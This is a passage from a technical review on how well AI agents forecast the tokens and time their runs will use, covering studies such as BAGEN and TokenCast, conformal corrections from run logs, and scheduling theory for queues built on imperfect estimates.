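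To check whether the example had caused the underestimates by drawing forecasts toward its own 1.25 million, Bai and colleagues removed it and repeated the test with Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2. They used these two because most of the other models stopped following the instructions without the example. The underestimates got worse, and the correlations fell to between 0.12 and 0.21. So the example had improved the forecasts, perhaps partly because a number in the millions pulled them up. An operator who asks for a token forecast without giving an example should expect larger underestimates than those in the main experiment.

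A 22-fold underestimate in tokens can be a much smaller error in dollars if repeated input is cached. At the rates for Claude Opus 5.5, the input for the 40-call run costs about 81 cents with every repeat cached, and reading the 90,000 tokens once costs about 45 cents. An estimate that left out re-reading would therefore be off by less than a factor of two. Without caching, the run's input would cost $7.84, and the error in dollars would be as large as the error in tokens. It seems better to ask the agent how many calls it expects to make and how much new text each will add, then have a program do the multiplication.

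But re-reading can't be the whole explanation, because the agents also underestimated their output tokens, which the model writes only once. They must also have underestimated how much they would write per call or how many calls they would need. Bai and colleagues found that the most expensive runs of a problem involved much more repeated viewing and editing of the same files, which would be hard to plan for.

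### Estimating what remains during a run

An agent partway through a job can see how much it has used and what has gone wrong, so its estimates should improve. Lin and colleagues tested this in *BAGEN* (June 2026) by replaying a model's own earlier runs, made without a budget. At every turn except the last, they gave the model a summary of the tokens used so far and a budget for the whole run. They asked it to estimate a range for the tokens it still needed to finish successfully, or to answer "impossible" if it couldn't do so within the budget. The rest of the recording showed how many tokens the run went on to use and whether it succeeded.

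The models were GPT-5.2 Instant, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3-235B. They worked in four environments. Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets, and a wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Search-R1 has questions that take several searches to answer. SWE-bench has software bugs like those above. In Warehouse, the agent runs a simulated electronics distributor and estimates how many weeks, dollars and how much storage it still needs. All the models ran with little or no reasoning and a limit of 800 output tokens per answer, so these results may understate what they could do with more reasoning.

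For a range that contains the actual remainder, the score is

1 − (width of the range) / (actual remainder),

with a minimum of zero. If the run goes on to use 80,000 tokens, the range 60,000 to 100,000 scores 0.5 and the range 75,000 to 85,000 scores 0.875. The range 40,000 to 160,000 scores zero, even though it contains the value, because it is wider than the value itself. An agent that honestly knows the remainder only to within a factor of two therefore gets nothing for saying so.

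On successful runs, the ranges contained the actual value in none to half of cases, depending on the model and the environment. On SWE-bench, GPT-5.2 did best with 44 percent and Qwen3-235B worst with 6.5 percent. The 44 percent is hard to judge because the prompt asked for a range as tight as possible that still covered the true value, but didn't say how often it should. But in the tests by Ouyang and colleagues, agents asked for 90 percent ranges during a run covered only 77 percent of outcomes.

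Lin and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to make these estimates on an easy version of Sokoban. Before training, its answers about whether the puzzle could still be finished were right 25.5 percent of the time, although always answering "impossible" would have scored 50 percent. Training on examples with correct answers raised its accuracy to about 90 percent. The ranges improved less: after further training with rewards, they contained the actual value 47 percent of the time, up from 10.5 percent at the start, and the middle of the range was typically off by 28 percent.

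After training, coverage reached at most 47 percent on Sokoban, but the same kind of training produced 57 percent on Search-R1 and 78.5 percent on Warehouse. Lin and colleagues describe 47 percent as the maximum, which is true only for Sokoban. Examples with wide ranges produced coverage above 90 percent on Sokoban, but the estimates were much less precise.

The scoring rule may also have kept coverage down, because it rewards narrow ranges and the training did the same. If an estimator believes that the remainder is equally likely to be anything from 50 to 150 tokens, the range with the highest expected score is about 96 to 150, which covers only 54 percent of the possibilities. Even a perfectly informed estimator in this position would therefore have coverage not far from 47 percent. An operator who wants ranges that contain the true value nine times in ten should train and score for that,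 and would probably have to do so separately for each kind of job. When Lin and colleagues moved trained estimators between Sokoban and Search-R1, the estimators kept only 17 to 36 percent of the reward they had earned on their original task.

### Optimism and late alarms

Lin and colleagues report that when a range missed the actual value, it was usually too low. This held for all twenty combinations of model and environment, at every stage of the run. They counted the direction of the misses but not their size, so operators can't use the result to calculate a correction factor. On SWE-bench, the estimates were still too low when the researchers gave the agents token counts that left out the repeated history, so the agents were also underestimating how much new work remained.

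Some of this optimism may come from what Lin and colleagues compared the estimates with. They asked the agent how many tokens it needed to finish successfully, then compared its answer with how many it went on to use, whether or not it succeeded. An agent that failed may have used many tokens going in circles, which would make its estimate for success look too low. This could also explain why weaker models appeared more optimistic. Qwen3-235B solved only 7 percent of its Sokoban puzzles, so nearly all of its estimates there came from failed runs. Lin and colleagues attribute the pattern to overconfidence, which is also possible, but they would need to separate successful from failed runs to show it.

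The agents were slow to detect failing runs. When failed runs had used 60 percent of their budget, the agents still rated more than 70 percent of them feasible, and that share dropped sharply only in the last fifth of the run. Later estimates were not always better than earlier ones. Gemini's feasibility estimates on Sokoban scored 22 points higher over the whole run than at the first estimate, while Qwen3-235B's on SWE-bench scored 12.5 points lower.

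But a run that failed may still have had a good chance of success at the halfway point. If seven out of ten continuations from that point would succeed, "feasible" is the right answer, yet Lin and colleagues would count it as wrong whenever the recorded run failed. Continuing the same run several times from the same point would show how many of the missed alarms were real mistakes. A probability of success would also be more useful to operators than a yes or no, because they could set the threshold according to what the job is worth.

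Lin and colleagues conclude that being good at a task and being good at estimating the resources it needs are largely separate abilities. They support this with a correlation of about 0.35, but describe it in three different ways. In the introduction, it is between success on the task and how often the estimated ranges contain the actual value. Later it is between success and judgments of feasibility, and later still between those judgments and how often the ranges contain the actual value. The last description fits best, because the correlation in their main results is 0.33 for that pair and about 0.44 and 0.45 for the other two. The published figure is therefore probably a correlation between two measures of estimation, which would not show how either relates to success.

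The correlations involving success are somewhat higher, but they rest on only 15 combinations because Warehouse has no success rate. With so few, a measured correlation of 0.44 could reflect a true correlation anywhere from about −0.1 to 0.8. The individual results are more persuasive. On SWE-bench, Opus 4.7 fixed the most bugs, Gemini judged feasibility best and GPT-5.2 gave the best ranges, so an operator can't assume that the most capable agent is also the best estimator.

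### Stopping a run on the agent's own alarm

Bai and colleagues found that agents generally used more tokens on the 100 problems that every model failed than on the 230 that every model solved. The difference was about 2 million tokens per problem for Kimi K2, but less than half a million for GPT-5. Across runs of the same problem, accuracy rose slightly from the cheapest run to the next cheapest and then levelled off.

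This suggests that operators could save tokens by stopping failing runs early. Lin and colleagues used their recordings to test the simplest rule, stopping a run the first time the agent answers "impossible". Depending on the model, this saved 28 to 64 percent of the tokens in failed runs and lowered the success rate by only 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. The savings were smallest with Opus 4.7, which raised the fewest false alarms, and largest with GPT-5.2, which had the highest false-alarm rate.

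These averages combine very different environments. For each one, this table shows the lowest and highest saving among the five models, and the false alarms of all five together:

| Environment | Tokens saved on failed runs | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 0 to 19% | 2 in 1,677 estimates |
| Sokoban | 11 to 48% | 15 in 2,843 estimates |
| SWE-bench | 7 to 51% | 0 in 2,560 estimates |
| Warehouse | 42 to 91% | 545 in 6,399 estimates |

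Warehouse accounts for the largest savings and for 97 percent of the false alarms. It is also the least like an ordinary job, because Lin and colleagues created its failures by giving half of the finished runs targets or budgets that they had missed. The SWE-bench row is more relevant to operators of coding agents. Its savings vary greatly between models, but no alarm was counted as false. The budget there was the median use of each model's runs, so an alarm on a run that succeeded over budget may not have counted as false.

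False alarms are also more frequent than they appear in the table, because the totals include estimates from failed runs, where an alarm can't be false. Qwen3-235B solved only about nine of its 128 Sokoban puzzles, so most of its 1,038 estimates must have come from failed runs. One false alarm is enough to end a run, so even a low rate per estimate can stop many long runs.

The savings don't account for the cost of asking for estimates. In the 40-call example, asking after every call means reading the history another 39 times. With caching, that adds about 39 cents to an input bill of 81 cents, before counting the answers. Opus 4.7 failed 28 percent of its SWE-bench runs, and its alarms saved 29 percent of the tokens in those runs. If the failed runs were about as long as the others, the alarms saved about 8 percent of all tokens, far less than the cost of asking after every call. Asking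 after every tenth call would add only about 3 cents, though some alarms would come later. The agent could also include an estimate in its normal output at each step, using a few extra tokens. This might change how the agent behaves, and Lin and colleagues left it to future work.

The alarm seems most useful as a reason to check a run or ask the user whether to continue. An operator who lets it stop runs automatically can make false alarms much less harmful by saving the session so that someone can resume it.

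### Too high for time, too low for tokens

Bai and colleagues tested eight agents, all of which underestimated their token use. The three agents in the main study by Ofengenden and Andriushchenko overestimated their time. These results may not conflict, even though a run that uses more tokens generally takes longer, because the two studies used different models and tasks and neither asked an agent for both estimates.

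Differences between models are unlikely to be the main reason that token forecasts were too low and time forecasts too high. GPT-5 was among the models that forecast too few tokens, and in Garikaparthi's tests its time forecasts were several times too high, including on six small jobs in which it worked as an agent. So the same model can make both errors, at least on different tasks.

Differences in task size may explain more. Garikaparthi's tasks lasted from seconds to about a minute, while fixing a typical SWE-bench bug can take an agent more than a million tokens. If an agent gives a middling answer whenever it is unsure, its forecasts will be too high for small jobs and too low for large ones, in any unit. The narrow range of the token forecasts fits this. However, the time forecasts in *AgentTime* rose nearly in proportion to the actual time, across tasks from about a minute to several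 hours, which would not happen if an agent gave a middling answer for every task.

The researchers also asked for estimates in different ways. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko used a single sentence to ask for an estimate in minutes, while Bai and colleagues had the agent inspect the code and plan the work in stages. Planning in stages could make forecasts too low, because plans tend to leave out failed attempts. But Bai and colleagues reported no time forecasts to compare with those in minutes, and their models underestimated tokens even more without the worked example.

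Another explanation is that agents know different things about time and tokens. They have learned how long tasks take people, which may pull their time forecasts up. They have seen much less text about the total tokens an agent run uses, and estimating from what they know about the length of files and answers would lead them to leave out the re-reading. This would explain why they overestimate time and underestimate tokens. It's hard to test, though, because researchers can't easily remove human durations from what a model has learned.

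Extra calls also increase input tokens faster than they increase time. Suppose an agent expects 20 calls of a minute each, but the run takes 40 calls of ten seconds each. The agent forecasts 20 minutes for a run that takes under seven, which is three times too high. With the starting context and growth from the earlier example, it also forecasts 580,000 input tokens for a run that uses 1,960,000, which is 3.4 times too low. Misjudging the number of calls and their speed is enough to produce both errors. This explanation seems the most plausible because it also covers the low output forecasts and the optimism in *BAGEN*, but it depends on agents expecting too few calls, which none of these studies measured.

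An experiment could separate these explanations by running agents several times on each of a set of tasks and recording the number of calls, the new and repeated tokens, the output and the time. The tasks would have to range from very short to very long. In separate sessions, the researchers would ask the same agents to forecast each quantity. Some of these sessions would also give the agent its generation speed and typical tool delays, and others would tell it that the harness resends the history at every call. At list prices, the 666 natural runs in *AgentTime* cost about $10,000, or $15 each, so running three agents on 50 tasks four times each would cost about $9,000, not counting the forecasts.

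If agents give mid-range forecasts whatever the task's length, both kinds of forecast should be too high on the short tasks and too low on the long ones. If they only overlook re-reading, the statement about the history should correct their input forecasts and leave their output forecasts unchanged. If they expect too few calls and think each call is slow, telling them their true speed should turn their time forecasts from too high to too low. In the example, the agent would then forecast 20 calls of ten seconds each, or about three minutes, for a run that takes nearly seven.

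Until someone runs this experiment, operators should correct time and token forecasts separately. If an agent's time forecasts are three times too high, dividing its token forecasts by three as well would make them even worse, and a cap based on them would stop many runs that were going well.

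## Replays of recorded runs: correcting the agent's number or replacing it

An operator can use a log of an agent's forecasts and the resources each run actually used to correct later forecasts without changing the agent. With enough runs in the log, the operator can also train a separate program to predict the resources a run will use, and stop asking the agent. Researchers test such programs by replaying recorded runs. Lin and colleagues used the same method in *BAGEN* to test agents' own estimates.

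### Correcting a forecast with ten past runs

Suppose an agent has finished ten jobs. For each one, the operator divides the actual time by the forecast, then sorts the ratios:

0.1, 0.15, 0.2, 0.25, 0.3, 0.35, 0.5, 0.7, 1.2, 2.5

The agent now forecasts 20 minutes for a new job. Multiplying that by the median ratio, 0.325, gives a planning estimate of 6.5 minutes, which the job is about as likely to exceed as not. Multiplying it by the largest ratio, 2.5, gives an upper bound of 50 minutes. About nine jobs in ten should finish within a bound set this way.

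The bound is two and a half times the forecast, even though eight of the ten forecasts were too high. Capping each run at its forecast because the agent usually overestimates would have stopped two of the ten before they finished. The mean ratio of 0.625 is better than the median for estimating the total time of many jobs, and it gives 12.5 minutes for this one. How much time to reserve depends on how harmful an overrun is compared with idle capacity.

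The 50-minute bound comes from split conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns past errors into ranges with a known coverage. Put the new job's unknown ratio together with the ten old ones. If nothing sets the new job apart in advance, its ratio is equally likely to take any of the eleven places in the sorted list. The chance that it comes last is 1 in 11, so the chance that it is no higher than 2.5 is 10 in 11, or 91 percent. With n past runs, the 90 percent bound uses the kth smallest ratio, where

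k = (n + 1) × 0.9, rounded up.

For ten runs, k is 10. For eight runs, k is 9, but there are only eight ratios, so eight runs can't support a 90 percent bound. An operator needs at least nine runs for a 90 percent bound and nineteen for a 95 percent bound.

The argument assumes that past and future runs are exchangeable, meaning that any order of the eleven runs was equally likely beforehand. This assumption fails if the agent got faster halfway through the log. Ten runs of the same job are also a poor guide to a different job. The argument doesn't require a normal distribution or a competent agent, though a bad forecaster gets a wide bound.

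An operator who fits a correction to the log has to split the runs, using some to fit the correction and others to compute the ratios for the bound, because a fitted correction looks better on the runs it was fitted to than it would on new runs. The bound in the example uses the agent's raw forecasts, so all ten runs can count.

The 91 percent is also an average over all the logs the operator could have collected. With ten runs, about one log in nine would give a bound that covers fewer than 80 percent of future jobs. With 100 runs, the true coverage is usually between 84 and 96 percent.

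The operator should also log runs that hit a cap and rank them above all the others, as if they were infinitely long. With 100 runs, the bound uses the 91st smallest ratio, so it stays finite even if nine runs were stopped.

### Regressing the actual time on the forecast

Multiplying by a past ratio assumes that jobs with twice the forecast take twice as long. That was far from true on ProgramBench, where Claude Opus 4.8's forecasts rose with runtime at a slope of only 0.24. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko got this slope by fitting the forecast to the runtime. Their fit is a sensible way to describe the agent, but using the same line in reverse to correct its forecasts gives absurd results.

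Suppose an operator's jobs typically take 20 minutes and the agent typically forecasts 90. If the slope is 0.24, the runtime has to rise by a factor of 2^(1/0.24), or about 18, before the fitted forecast doubles. Inverting the fitted line would then turn a forecast of 180 minutes into an estimate of six hours. This treats every difference between two forecasts as a difference between the jobs, when most of it is noise.

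The operator should instead regress the actual time on the forecast. On logarithmic scales, the slope of that line is

r² / β,

where β is the slope of forecast on actual and r is the correlation between the two. If β is 0.24 and r is 0.3 (an invented value), the new slope is 0.375, and a doubled forecast adds only 30 percent to the predicted time:

| Forecast | Line read backwards | Past ratio | Actual regressed on forecast |
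|---|---|---|---|
| 45 min | 1 min | 10 min | 15 min |
| 90 min | 20 min | 20 min | 20 min |
| 180 min | 6 hours | 40 min | 26 min |

As the correlation falls to zero, every prediction in the last column approaches 20 minutes, which is the right prediction when the forecast contains no information about the job. The methods differ less, though still noticeably, for agents with slopes near 0.9, as in the main study. With a slope of 0.89 and a correlation of 0.8 (also invented), if the forecast is four times the usual figure, regression predicts 2.7 times the usual runtime, while reading the line backwards gives 4.7 times.

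Sorting the log by actual length can mislead an operator in a similar way. In an earlier study with Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko found that forecasts were closer to the truth for tasks that ran longer. This doesn't by itself justify a smaller correction for long jobs, because the operator doesn't know the actual length before a run. Jobs that ran long partly by chance also end up in the long group, where they make the forecasts look less inflated. Sorting by forecast avoids both problems.

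Ten runs are too few to estimate a slope well, so the past ratio of actual to forecast is probably the safer starting point. If the ratios fall as forecasts rise, the 90 percent bound may still hold across all jobs, but it will be too loose for high forecasts and too tight for low ones. Correcting the forecasts by regression first, then using other runs to set the bound from the ratio of actual to corrected forecast, fixes most of this.

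Similar corrections for human estimates are much older. In 1979 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed a procedure for correcting intuitive forecasts. The forecaster looks up how similar past cases turned out, judges how well such forecasts usually track outcomes, and moves the forecast further toward the average of those cases the worse the tracking is. A poor forecaster's number moves most of the way, as in the last column of the table. Planners of roads and railways later adopted a simpler version, reference-class forecasting, in which they add the overrun that similar projects had. In 2007 the programmer Joel Spolsky described evidence-based scheduling for software teams. It divides each of a developer's new estimates by a ratio drawn at random from that developer's record, and repeats this many times to get a spread of finishing dates.

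An operator can collect such a record much faster for an agent than for a person, because an agent can run fifty metered jobs in a day. But the vendor may replace the model a month later.

### Predicting the cost without asking the agent

The simplest replacement for an agent's forecast is the median of past runs on similar jobs. It is easy to compute, but it gives every job in the class the same estimate. Human difficulty ratings help a little to tell the jobs apart. In the bug-fixing runs of Bai and colleagues, though, 6.7 percent of the bugs experts had rated at under 15 minutes took more tokens than the average bug rated at over an hour.

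TokenCast, a forecasting system that Ouyang and colleagues published in September 2026, makes its first forecast before the run, using the task text and the configuration. After every call, it updates the forecast using data the harness has also recorded, such as the length of the last input, the items left on the agent's to-do list, and the number of calls since the agent last made progress. It doesn't query a language model, and its updates take about 33 milliseconds in total over a typical bug-fixing run.

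Its method rests on a piece of bookkeeping. Take any stretch of consecutive calls and record the number of calls n, the growth in context g, and the tokens used C. If the stretch started with L tokens of context, define a remainder

b = C − nL.

The remainder holds everything beyond re-reading the starting context, so it includes the new output and the growth within the stretch. If stretch B follows stretch A, the two together have

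- n = n_A + n_B
- g = g_A + g_B
- b = b_A + b_B + n_B × g_A.

Suppose stretch A starts with 10,000 tokens of context, makes four calls, adds 6,000 tokens and uses 52,000. Its remainder is 52,000 − 4 × 10,000 = 12,000. Stretch B then starts at 16,000, makes five calls and uses 87,000, so its remainder is 87,000 − 5 × 16,000 = 7,000. The combined remainder is 12,000 + 7,000 + 5 × 6,000 = 49,000, and the total is 9 × 10,000 + 49,000 = 139,000, which equals 52,000 + 87,000. The 5 × 6,000 term counts the tokens used to reread A's additions in each of B's five calls. A predictor that learned only the average token use of each stretch would miss them.

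The identity splits the hard question of how many tokens are left into the number of calls still to come, the growth in context, and the remainder. It holds for any run, so it can't produce a forecast without estimates of these quantities. TokenCast predicts them for the next stretch and for the rest of the run, then uses the identity to combine them. It also predicts the remaining total directly. A further model, trained on the errors in past predictions, corrects the result.

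The identity seems to help only after the run has begun. For GPT-5.4 on software bugs, the combined prediction was worse than the direct one before the start: its error was 87 percent of a median guess's error, compared with 82 percent for the direct prediction. After calls had finished, the combined prediction was better, at 66 percent compared with 72 percent.

When the context is long, a small mishap can add many tokens to a run. In one recorded run, Qwen3.8-27B was given a question about a document, with a starting input of 129,714 tokens. It worked out its answer in the first call but failed to save it because the answer file already existed. Replacing the file and checking the result took five more calls. The run used 787,465 tokens, of which 778,284 came from reading the starting input six times, once per call. TokenCast had forecast 526,000 tokens before the run and raised this to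 835,000 after the failed save.

Ouyang and colleagues mention two other systems from 2026 that learn from logs or features of past work. Chimera predicts a workflow's remaining output, and Pythia infers a workflow's likely path and the length of each role's output. Both predict how much the models will write but leave out the repeated input.

### How well TokenCast did

Ouyang and colleagues collected 11,712 recorded runs of 240 tasks, using six models and two harnesses. The tasks were 144 software bugs and 96 questions that required searching, academic knowledge or reading long documents. They never split a task's runs between training and testing, so TokenCast was always tested on tasks it had not trained on. They compared TokenCast with the agent's own estimate, obtained much as Bai and colleagues had done, and with three methods for predicting the length of a single response, which they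 had to adapt.

TokenCast's predictions before the run had an average error 2.2 percent higher than the best rival's. When it predicted the remaining tokens after each completed call, its error was 27.8 percent lower than the best rival's, and it beat every rival in all 24 combinations of model and benchmark. This comparison is strict because Ouyang and colleagues picked the best rival separately for each combination, which an operator couldn't do in advance. But even compared with the agent's own estimate alone, TokenCast's predictions before the run were more accurate in only 11 of the 24 combinations.

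More data might improve the early forecasts. In each test, TokenCast trained on only two fifths of the tasks, about 58 bugs, and the text of so few bug reports is little help in forecasting a run on a new bug. Observing the run's first few calls helps a lot more.

TokenCast's ranges were also more reliable than the agent's. Both were meant to cover 90 percent of outcomes. Before the run, TokenCast's covered 82.0 percent and the agent's 52.7 percent, though TokenCast's were more than twice as wide. The comparison isn't quite fair, because Ouyang and colleagues had widened TokenCast's ranges based on its misses on held-out tasks, but not the agent's. Widening the agent's ranges in the same way would probably have brought their coverage much closer to 90 percent.

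More surprisingly, TokenCast itself fell short after this calibration, which is conformal in form. The test used 48 repeatedly run tasks, half of them bugs, compared with 60 percent in the full set. That shift breaks exchangeability, which conformal methods assume. The calibration also relied on only about 48 tasks at a time, however many runs each had, so chance may explain part of the gap. After completed calls, coverage was 91.2 percent.

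Finally, Ouyang and colleagues tested TokenCast as a way to stop runs early, by replaying 288 bug-fixing runs of GPT-5.4 under seven token budgets. A run stopped as soon as the tokens used plus TokenCast's cautious prediction of the rest exceeded the budget. Compared with an ordinary cap, this saved 21.3 percent of tokens on average, from 34.6 percent at the tightest budget to 7.8 percent at the loosest. The savings come from runs that would have hit the cap anyway, and few runs reach a loose one.

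The same share of runs reached their recorded end under both rules, so TokenCast must have stopped hardly any that would have finished within the budget. Ouyang and colleagues didn't measure how many bugs the agents still fixed, but that number should also be nearly the same if nearly the same runs finish.

The agent's own estimates did badly in this role. When the agent was asked for an estimate after every call, runs used about 300,000 tokens on average, compared with 215,000 under an ordinary cap, and fewer runs finished.

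### When the agent's number adds something

The median of past runs is the natural baseline for an agent's forecast, since an operator with a log can easily calculate it. Averaged over the 24 combinations in the results of Ouyang and colleagues, the agent's estimate before the run had an error 21 percent lower than the median's, so it reflects information that the median leaves out. But TokenCast, a program that reads only the task description and settings, did about as well without the substantial resources the agent uses to inspect the files.

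The results are different for estimates made during a run. TokenCast's error on the remaining tokens was 41 percent lower than the median's, while the agent's was only 9 percent lower. The median here is a single number used at every point in every run, so it ignores how much of the run is already done. It is surprising that an agent that can see its whole history does so little better.

These averages may understate how useful the agent's estimates are, because Ouyang and colleagues used them uncorrected. The averages also don't show whether the agent and TokenCast base their estimates on the same information. The agent might find from the code that a fix will touch twenty files, while TokenCast might use the bug report to place the bug in a troublesome class. A prediction using both should then be more accurate than either alone. An operator can check this by regressing actual use on both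 the agent's forecast and the median for that kind of job, then testing the result on other runs. If including the forecast doesn't reduce the error on those runs, it isn't worth generating.

On bugs, GPT-5.4's estimates before the run missed by 32 percent of average use, which seems much better than the large underestimates that Bai and colleagues found. Part of the reason is that the runs were similar in size, so even using the median as the estimate for every run missed by only 38 percent. The prompt may also have helped, because it included a point missing from Bai and colleagues' prompt, that rereading earlier content in a later request counts as new input.

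The agent's own estimate is most useful when the log contains no similar tasks. Ouyang and colleagues also trained TokenCast on released runs from nine kinds of work and tested it on a tenth. TokenCast's error after each call was 1.47 times that of the agent's own estimate. The ratio fell to 0.91 when ten tasks of the new kind were added to the training data, and to 0.85 with twenty. An operator who takes on a new kind of job could therefore start with the agent's forecasts and switch to TokenCast after adding ten or twenty of the new tasks to its training data.

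### What breaks a correction

Changing the harness can make a correction useless. When Ouyang and colleagues trained TokenCast on runs from one harness and tested it on runs from OpenHands, the error of its pre-run estimates was 4 percent higher than that of using the OpenHands median as the estimate. When they trained it on OpenHands runs, the error was 17 percent lower. A conversion factor between harnesses wouldn't solve this, because the change affected token use differently across models. On bugs, Qwen3.8-27B's median use fell from 526,000 tokens to 212,000 in OpenHands, while Claude Opus 4.6's rose from 258,000 to 471,000. Models seem to differ more consistently within a single harness. Bai and colleagues ranked models by token use and found much the same order on bugs that every model solved as on bugs that every model failed.

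TokenCast also had trouble with a new model. Its predictions of the remaining output tokens were 1 to 7 percent worse than using the new model's own median, even with up to 20 of that model's tasks added. Other changes did less damage. When GPT-5.4's reasoning effort was switched from low to off, the old predictor was as accurate on the remaining tokens as one trained on the new setting, though the switch changed median use by only about an eighth. On bugs that took more calls than any in training, the error rose by at most 7.8 percent.

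Serving speed affects corrections for time but not for tokens. If generating text takes 60 percent of a run and the provider doubles the generation speed, the run becomes 30 percent shorter and every time ratio in the log is out of date. An operator who records model time and tool time separately can rescale the model time and keep the tool time as it is. A change in the mix of jobs is harder to see, because the overall median may have moved while each kind of job kept its own ratio. Keeping a separate log for each kind avoids this problem, as long as each log has enough runs to calculate a bound.

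A correction can also stop working if the agent learns about it. Suppose the agent in the first example reads that its forecasts are usually three times too high, and lowers its next one from 20 minutes to 6.5. If the operator still applies the old ratios, the planned time drops to two minutes and the bound to 16 minutes, even though the job hasn't changed.

Showing the agent the corrected figure is risky too. GPT-6 Astra is good at working for a requested time, so if it sees a figure of 6.5 minutes, it may stop at 6.5 minutes. The logged time would then match the correction without testing whether it was accurate. It's safer to keep the figure out of the prompt.

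Operators can catch most of these failures by counting overruns. If a 90 percent bound still holds, twenty new runs should include five or more overruns only about 4 percent of the time. If there are that many, the operator should set the old ratios aside and collect at least nine new ones, the minimum needed for a 90 percent bound.

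## Theory and serving tests: what a wrong estimate costs a scheduler

A scheduler that takes jobs in order of arrival may leave a one-minute job waiting behind a ten-hour one. With estimates of run time, it can run the short job first, but agents' estimates are typically off by a factor of two or three. Theory gives a fairly good idea of how much of the benefit remains with errors of that size. Most of the practical tests were done on servers that schedule single model responses.

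### Running the shortest job first

Three jobs that need 1, 2 and 10 minutes arrive together at a machine that runs one job at a time. If the shortest goes first, they finish after 1, 3 and 13 minutes, a mean of 5.7. If the scheduler mistakes the 10-minute job for the shortest, they finish after 10, 11 and 13 minutes, a mean of 11.3. The machine works for 13 minutes either way, so the mistake lengthens the average wait but uses no extra computing time.

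Some mistakes cause much less delay. Swapping the two short jobs raises the mean completion time only from 5.7 to 6.0 minutes. Tripling every estimate, to 3, 6 and 30 minutes, adds no delay because the order stays the same. But an operator who used the tripled estimates to reserve machine time would reserve 39 minutes for 13 minutes of work.

The forecasts in *AgentTime* typically missed by a factor of about 2.6 after the bias was divided out. If such errors are lognormal and independent between jobs, and forecasts rise in proportion to runtime, a scheduler would put two jobs in the right order 66 percent of the time when one is twice as long as the other, 79 percent when it is four times as long, and 91 percent when it is ten times as long. The scheduler is therefore less likely to misorder jobs of very different lengths, but those mistakes add more waiting time. Swapping neighbouring jobs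 of 1 and 2 minutes so that the longer runs first adds one minute to the total waiting time, while doing the same with jobs of 1 and 10 minutes adds nine.

A worst-case example is a queue of 300 one-minute jobs and 100 nine-minute jobs, all estimated at three minutes, so the scheduler can't tell them apart. The mean completion time is 5 hours if the short jobs happen to go first, 15 hours if the long ones do, and about 10 hours in a random order.

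Ayalon and Cohen (2026), in *The Exact Robustness of Smith's Rule with Predicted Processing Times*, proved that this threefold loss is the limit for errors of this size. They studied Smith's rule, which divides each job's urgency (the harm done by a minute's delay) by its length and runs the job with the highest result first. If all jobs are equally urgent, this is shortest-job-first. On one machine, the rule's total delay, weighted by urgency, is at most √α times the best possible, where α is the largest factor of overestimation multiplied by the largest factor of underestimation. In the example both factors are 3, so α is 9 and the limit is 3. No deterministic rule that runs each job without interruption can guarantee a lower limit, even if α is known in advance.

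Adding machines doesn't help much. Even with exact estimates, Smith's rule on several identical machines can produce a total weighted completion time up to 21 percent above that of the best schedule. Once α reaches 4, which takes errors of only a factor of two in each direction, the limit is √α, as on one machine. A single absurd estimate makes the guarantee useless. Fable 5.1 forecast zero minutes for two tasks in *AgentTime*, which makes α infinite. Operators can avoid this by replacing any estimate outside the range of past runs with the nearest length in the log.

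### Hedging against bad estimates

A scheduler that can pause jobs can also ignore the estimates and give every unfinished job an equal share of the machine, which is called round-robin. Its total completion time is at most twice the best possible. In the three-job example, the jobs finish after 3, 5 and 13 minutes, a mean of 7.0.

Kumar, Purohit and Svitkina (2024), in *Improving Online Algorithms via ML Predictions*, a corrected version of a 2018 paper, combined the two approaches. Their algorithm gives a fraction λ of the machine to the job with the shortest estimate and splits the rest equally among all unfinished jobs, including that one. With λ at one half and three jobs left, the favoured job gets two thirds of the machine and the others get a sixth each. These are the mean completion times for the example:

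| | Estimates in the right order | 10-minute job taken for the shortest |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest estimate first | 5.7 min | 11.3 min |
| Equal shares | 7.0 min | 7.0 min |
| Half and half | 6.1 min | 9.7 min |

This trade-off is between consistency and robustness. An algorithm's consistency is the largest ratio of its total completion time to the best possible total when the estimates are perfect. Its robustness is the largest ratio when the estimates can be anything. Following the estimates blindly gives a consistency of 1, the best possible, but no fixed limit on robustness. With equal sharing, both values are 2.

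For their combined algorithm, Kumar and colleagues proved that the ratio is at most the smaller of

(1/λ) × (1 + 2η/n) and 2/(1 − λ),

where n is the number of jobs and η is the sum of the errors, in units no longer than the shortest job. Take 100 jobs, the shortest lasting one minute, with λ at one half. If the estimates are off by 15 seconds on average, the first expression is 2 × 1.5 = 3 and the second is 4, so the schedule is at most three times as slow as the best. If the average error is more than 30 seconds, only the limit of 4 applies. Agents' forecasts miss by minutes, so an operator should count on the 4.

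However, if the estimates put the jobs in the right order, the limit is (1 + λ)/(2λ), or 1.5 when λ is one half, no matter how far off the estimates are. This better guarantee therefore applies even when an agent's forecasts are all three times too high.

These limits matter mainly for long queues. *Optimal Robustness-Consistency Trade-offs for Learning-Augmented Online Algorithms* (Wei and Zhang, 2020) points out that any schedule for n jobs that keeps the machine busy is at most n times worse than the best, so a guarantee of 4 adds nothing for three jobs. The paper also shows that an algorithm with perfect consistency can't guarantee anything better than n, so an operator who wants protection needs some hedging.

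*Pareto-optimal Non-Clairvoyant Scheduling with Predictions* (Benomar and Perchet, October 2026) first established the best possible trade-off for deterministic algorithms. With robustness fixed at 4, its formula gives a consistency of 1.08, compared with 1.5 for the half-and-half split. The fixed split wastes time by hedging at the same rate throughout. The paper's algorithm tracks the ratio of the waiting time so far to the least possible if every unfinished job ended at that moment. It runs the job with the shortest estimate alone while this ratio stays within a chosen limit, and gives the other jobs a share only when needed to stay within that limit.

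This algorithm uses only the predicted order of the jobs, and Benomar and Perchet proved that knowing the predicted sizes as well wouldn't improve the trade-off. So an operator who only wants to order a queue could ask the agent to rank the jobs instead of forecasting minutes. Garikaparthi's models ranked random pairs of tasks almost perfectly, but those tasks were single responses, so ranking would be worth testing on agent runs first.

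All these hedging results assume that pausing a job uses no resources. But a paused agent still occupies its container, and if its cached history expires while it waits, its next call costs more. Equal sharing among a hundred agents could therefore be much less efficient than the theory implies. Switching between only a few jobs at a time, with turns short enough that each job resumes before its cache expires, would avoid most of this overhead.

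### When jobs keep arriving

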